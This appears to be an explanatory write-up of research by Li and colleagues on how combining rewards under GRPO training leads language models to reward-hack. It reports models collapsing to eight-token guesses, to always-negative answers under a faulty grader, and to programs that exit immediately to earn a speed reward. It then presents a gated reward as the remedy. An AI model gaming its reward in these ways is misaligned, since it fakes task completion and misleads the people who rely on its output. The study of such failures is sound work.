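Li and colleagues call a rule symmetric if swapping the two goals' scores doesn't change the reward. Their first theorem covers symmetric rules under which meeting another goal never lowers the reward and meeting one goal earns more than meeting none. If η and ρ are both below 1, the probability of choosing shortcut approaches 1 when a policy is trained on such a rule with GRPO, whatever the starting policy.

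The two actions have the same chance of joint success, so the difference between their average rewards comes from the remaining cases:

$$(1 - \eta)(1 - \rho) \times (\text{reward for one goal} - \text{reward for none})$$

Shortcut has a higher expected reward than solve whenever solve sometimes fails. With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and an equal-weight average as the reward, shortcut earns 0.55 and solve earns 0.505. The rest of the proof shows that GRPO's standardisation preserves shortcut's advantage, since an answer's standardised score never falls when its reward rises. Training first eliminates idle, then moves from solve to shortcut.

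The switch can take a long time. In one calculation, the agent starts with a 45% chance of choosing solve and a 5% chance of choosing shortcut. Solve becomes more common at first, and shortcut takes about 10,000 updates to reach 99%. If the owner really values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the true value of the agent's behaviour falls from near 0.83, the value of solve, towards 0.19. An owner who watched only the early updates would think training was going well.

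This result follows largely from the model's assumptions that the shortcut is perfectly reliable and is as likely as honest effort to satisfy both goals. Under those assumptions, the shortcut has the higher average reward. The theorem adds that a good starting policy will not last under training and that comparing answers within a group will not correct the imbalance.

### Short guesses under the sum and the product

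Li and colleagues then trained real language models for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems, capping answers at 512 tokens. One set of runs rewarded correctness and brevity, and counted any answer under 200 tokens as brief. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The pass@4 column gives the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct.

| Reward used in training | pass@4 | Average length (tokens) | Correct and brief |
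|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| Sum, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

For pass/fail terms, the minimum and the product both give 1 when every goal passes and 0 otherwise, whatever the weights. The results in the minimum row therefore apply to the product too, which did no better than the sum. Both rewards produced a model that guesses without working through the problem. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, a smaller Qwen model trained on the sum output 1, using eight tokens. The same model trained on correctness alone reached the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens, which was just too long to count as brief.

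More elaborate ways of adding rewards together also failed. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO favours whichever reward varies most, and proposes standardising each reward separately before adding them. This method reached a pass@4 of 0.217 in Li and colleagues' test.

A second set of runs simulated a faulty grader by rewarding any negative final answer, although the correct answer is negative in only about 5% of the problems. On Qwen3-4B, training on correctness alone gave a pass@4 of 0.634, while the sum gave 0.041 and the minimum gave 0.051. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the minimum came closer to correctness alone, at 0.387 against 0.481.

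### Why multiplying didn't help

The theorem doesn't predict the product's failure because it applies only to rules that reward meeting one goal more than meeting none, and a product of pass/fail terms gives 0 in both cases. Li and colleagues attribute the results of the negative-answer runs to scarce reward, since the minimum can give a reward only on the 5% of problems whose true answer is negative. On the other 95%, correct and wrong answers both score 0, so nothing discourages wrong answers.

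In their small model, a product reward doesn't distinguish shortcut from solve, because each earns 1 with probability η and 0 otherwise. If η is above 0, training settles on whichever of the two actions started out more likely, by the same argument Li and colleagues use for a related tie. If η is 0, neither action ever earns a reward.

The figures suggest that training on the product got stuck. The last column of the table is also each model's average product, which was 0.205 for the model trained on the product and 0.332 for the one trained with the gate. A policy that scored much higher on the product was therefore available, but training on the product didn't reach it.

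The model's starting point probably explains why. Before training, Qwen3-4B got about 5% of answers right, and its average answer nearly filled the 512-token limit. Only 1.1% of answers were brief, but roughly a quarter of those were correct, so becoming brief was the quickest way to earn the product reward. Once a model only guesses, it never writes out a solution that training could reinforce. Another run by Li and colleagues supports this reading. It used a constraint that at least half of the answers be brief, and once the model met it, the extra reward for brevity fell to zero within about 20 steps. The model trained on correctness alone for the rest of the run but still finished with nine-token guesses and a pass@4 of 0.222.

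Stronger starting models avoided the trap. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters began by answering about half of an easier set of problems correctly. Trained on the minimum, with a 128-token limit for brevity, they learned to fit their reasoning inside the limit and got between 55% and 62% of answers right. Training on correctness alone gave about 77%, so the brevity goal still lowered accuracy. The problems, the limit and the model family all differed from the Qwen runs, so the comparison only suggests that the stronger start helped. In the negative-answer test, the minimum ruined both Llama models.

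Standard fixes for a product's zeros, such as a floor, also work poorly here. With a floor of 0.01 and equal weights, an answer gets a reward of 1 for meeting both goals, 0.1 for meeting one and 0.01 for meeting neither. This rule treats the goals symmetrically and gives a higher reward for meeting one than for meeting neither, so the theorem applies again and predicts that the shortcut will win.

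Taking the logarithm has the same problem. The logarithm of a floored pass/fail term is 0 when the term passes and a fixed negative number when it fails, so adding these logarithms just counts the failures. After GRPO's standardisation, this is identical to an equal-weight sum. Li and colleagues confirmed this with a "soft AND" that adds logarithms of smoothed scores. With the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B got 20.0% of answers right under the soft AND and 20.7% under the sum.

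### A gate is a product with one forgiving factor

Li and colleagues' solution, *trust-anchored gating*, gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct:

$$R = R_P \times \frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the value used in the main experiments, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a brief correct answer earns 1. The formula is a product whose first factor can be 0 but whose second is always at least 1/(1 + λ), so a correct answer always earns something.

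The second factor is the priority offset from Fulfillment Priority Logic, (*f* + δ)/(1 + δ), with δ set to 1/λ. The gate therefore differs from the product that failed only in where the auxiliary goal's zero is.

In the three-action model, with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, solve now earns an average of 0.505 and shortcut earns 0.1. A second theorem shows that GRPO converges on solve from any starting policy and for any positive λ, as long as ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

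The gate also makes more groups informative. Qwen3-4B started with a pass@4 of 0.076, so on problems like those in the test, at least 7.6% of groups of eight would contain a correct answer. Only 0.3% of answers were both correct and brief, so at most about 2.4% of groups would contain an answer that was both.

With the gate, Qwen3-4B's answers were 44% shorter than with a reward for correctness alone, and its pass@4 was about five points lower. On Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy was between 25% and 28% for values of λ from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31% for correctness alone and 12% for the sum. In the negative-answer test, the gate matched correctness alone on all five Qwen and Llama models.

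Li and colleagues also trained models to write programs, rewarding speed alongside passing the tests. When any program that finished within 3 milliseconds earned the speed reward, Qwen3-1.7B trained on the sum learned to write programs that exit immediately, and its pass@4 fell to zero. With the gate, pass@4 was 0.335, about the same as when training on correctness alone. These runs didn't include the minimum, so they don't show how a plain product would perform.

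Giving the auxiliary goal a small weight in a sum is less reliable than using a gate. On Qwen3-4B a weight of 0.1 prevented the collapse into negative answers, but on Qwen3-1.7B every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 ended in collapse. The cause is that GRPO standardises rewards within each group. When none of the answers in a group is correct, as often happens on hard problems, the rewards are 0 and 0.1, and standardisation gives that gap the same effect as a gap of 1.

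For the same reason, a designer using GRPO shouldn't set a minimum correctness score above zero in a gate. If wrong answers scored 0.0001 for correctness instead of 0, a brief wrong answer would get a reward of 0.0001 and a long one 0.00005. In a group with no correct answers, standardising the rewards would magnify that difference into a strong push towards brief wrong answers.

### What the gate leaves unsolved

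To decide which goal comes first, Li and colleagues propose training a copy of the model on each goal alone for 300 steps, then choosing the goal whose copy has moved least from the original. They reason that a reward with an easy loophole leads to text the original model would almost never write, such as the same negative number after every question. Correctness was chosen in every setting they tried, and the other goal's copy moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far. But each test paired correctness with an artificial reward that is easy to exploit. A useless goal that happened to match what the model already tends to write would also produce little movement, and they acknowledge that low movement doesn't guarantee a trustworthy goal.

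The method also assumes that one goal should take priority. Someone who cares equally about accuracy and safety has no obvious way to choose which should be the gate. Gating on both means multiplying two terms that can each be 0, which brings back groups in which no response earns a reward. Li and colleagues leave the case of several primary goals to future work.

The proofs cover two pass/fail goals, three actions, and the average update instead of the random ones that real training makes. They guarantee that solve wins eventually, but in one calculation where solve rarely succeeded on its own, this took 1.2 million updates. A gate also can't create correct answers for the model to learn from. If every answer to a problem is wrong, the whole group scores 0, just as it would under a plain product.

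Accuracy alone can hide a collapse on problems that are too hard for the model. When Li and colleagues trained the smaller Llama model on the harder set, it reached 20.1% accuracy when rewarded only for correctness, 17.9% with the gated reward and 17.2% with the summed reward. With the summed reward, however, its typical answer was only eight tokens long.
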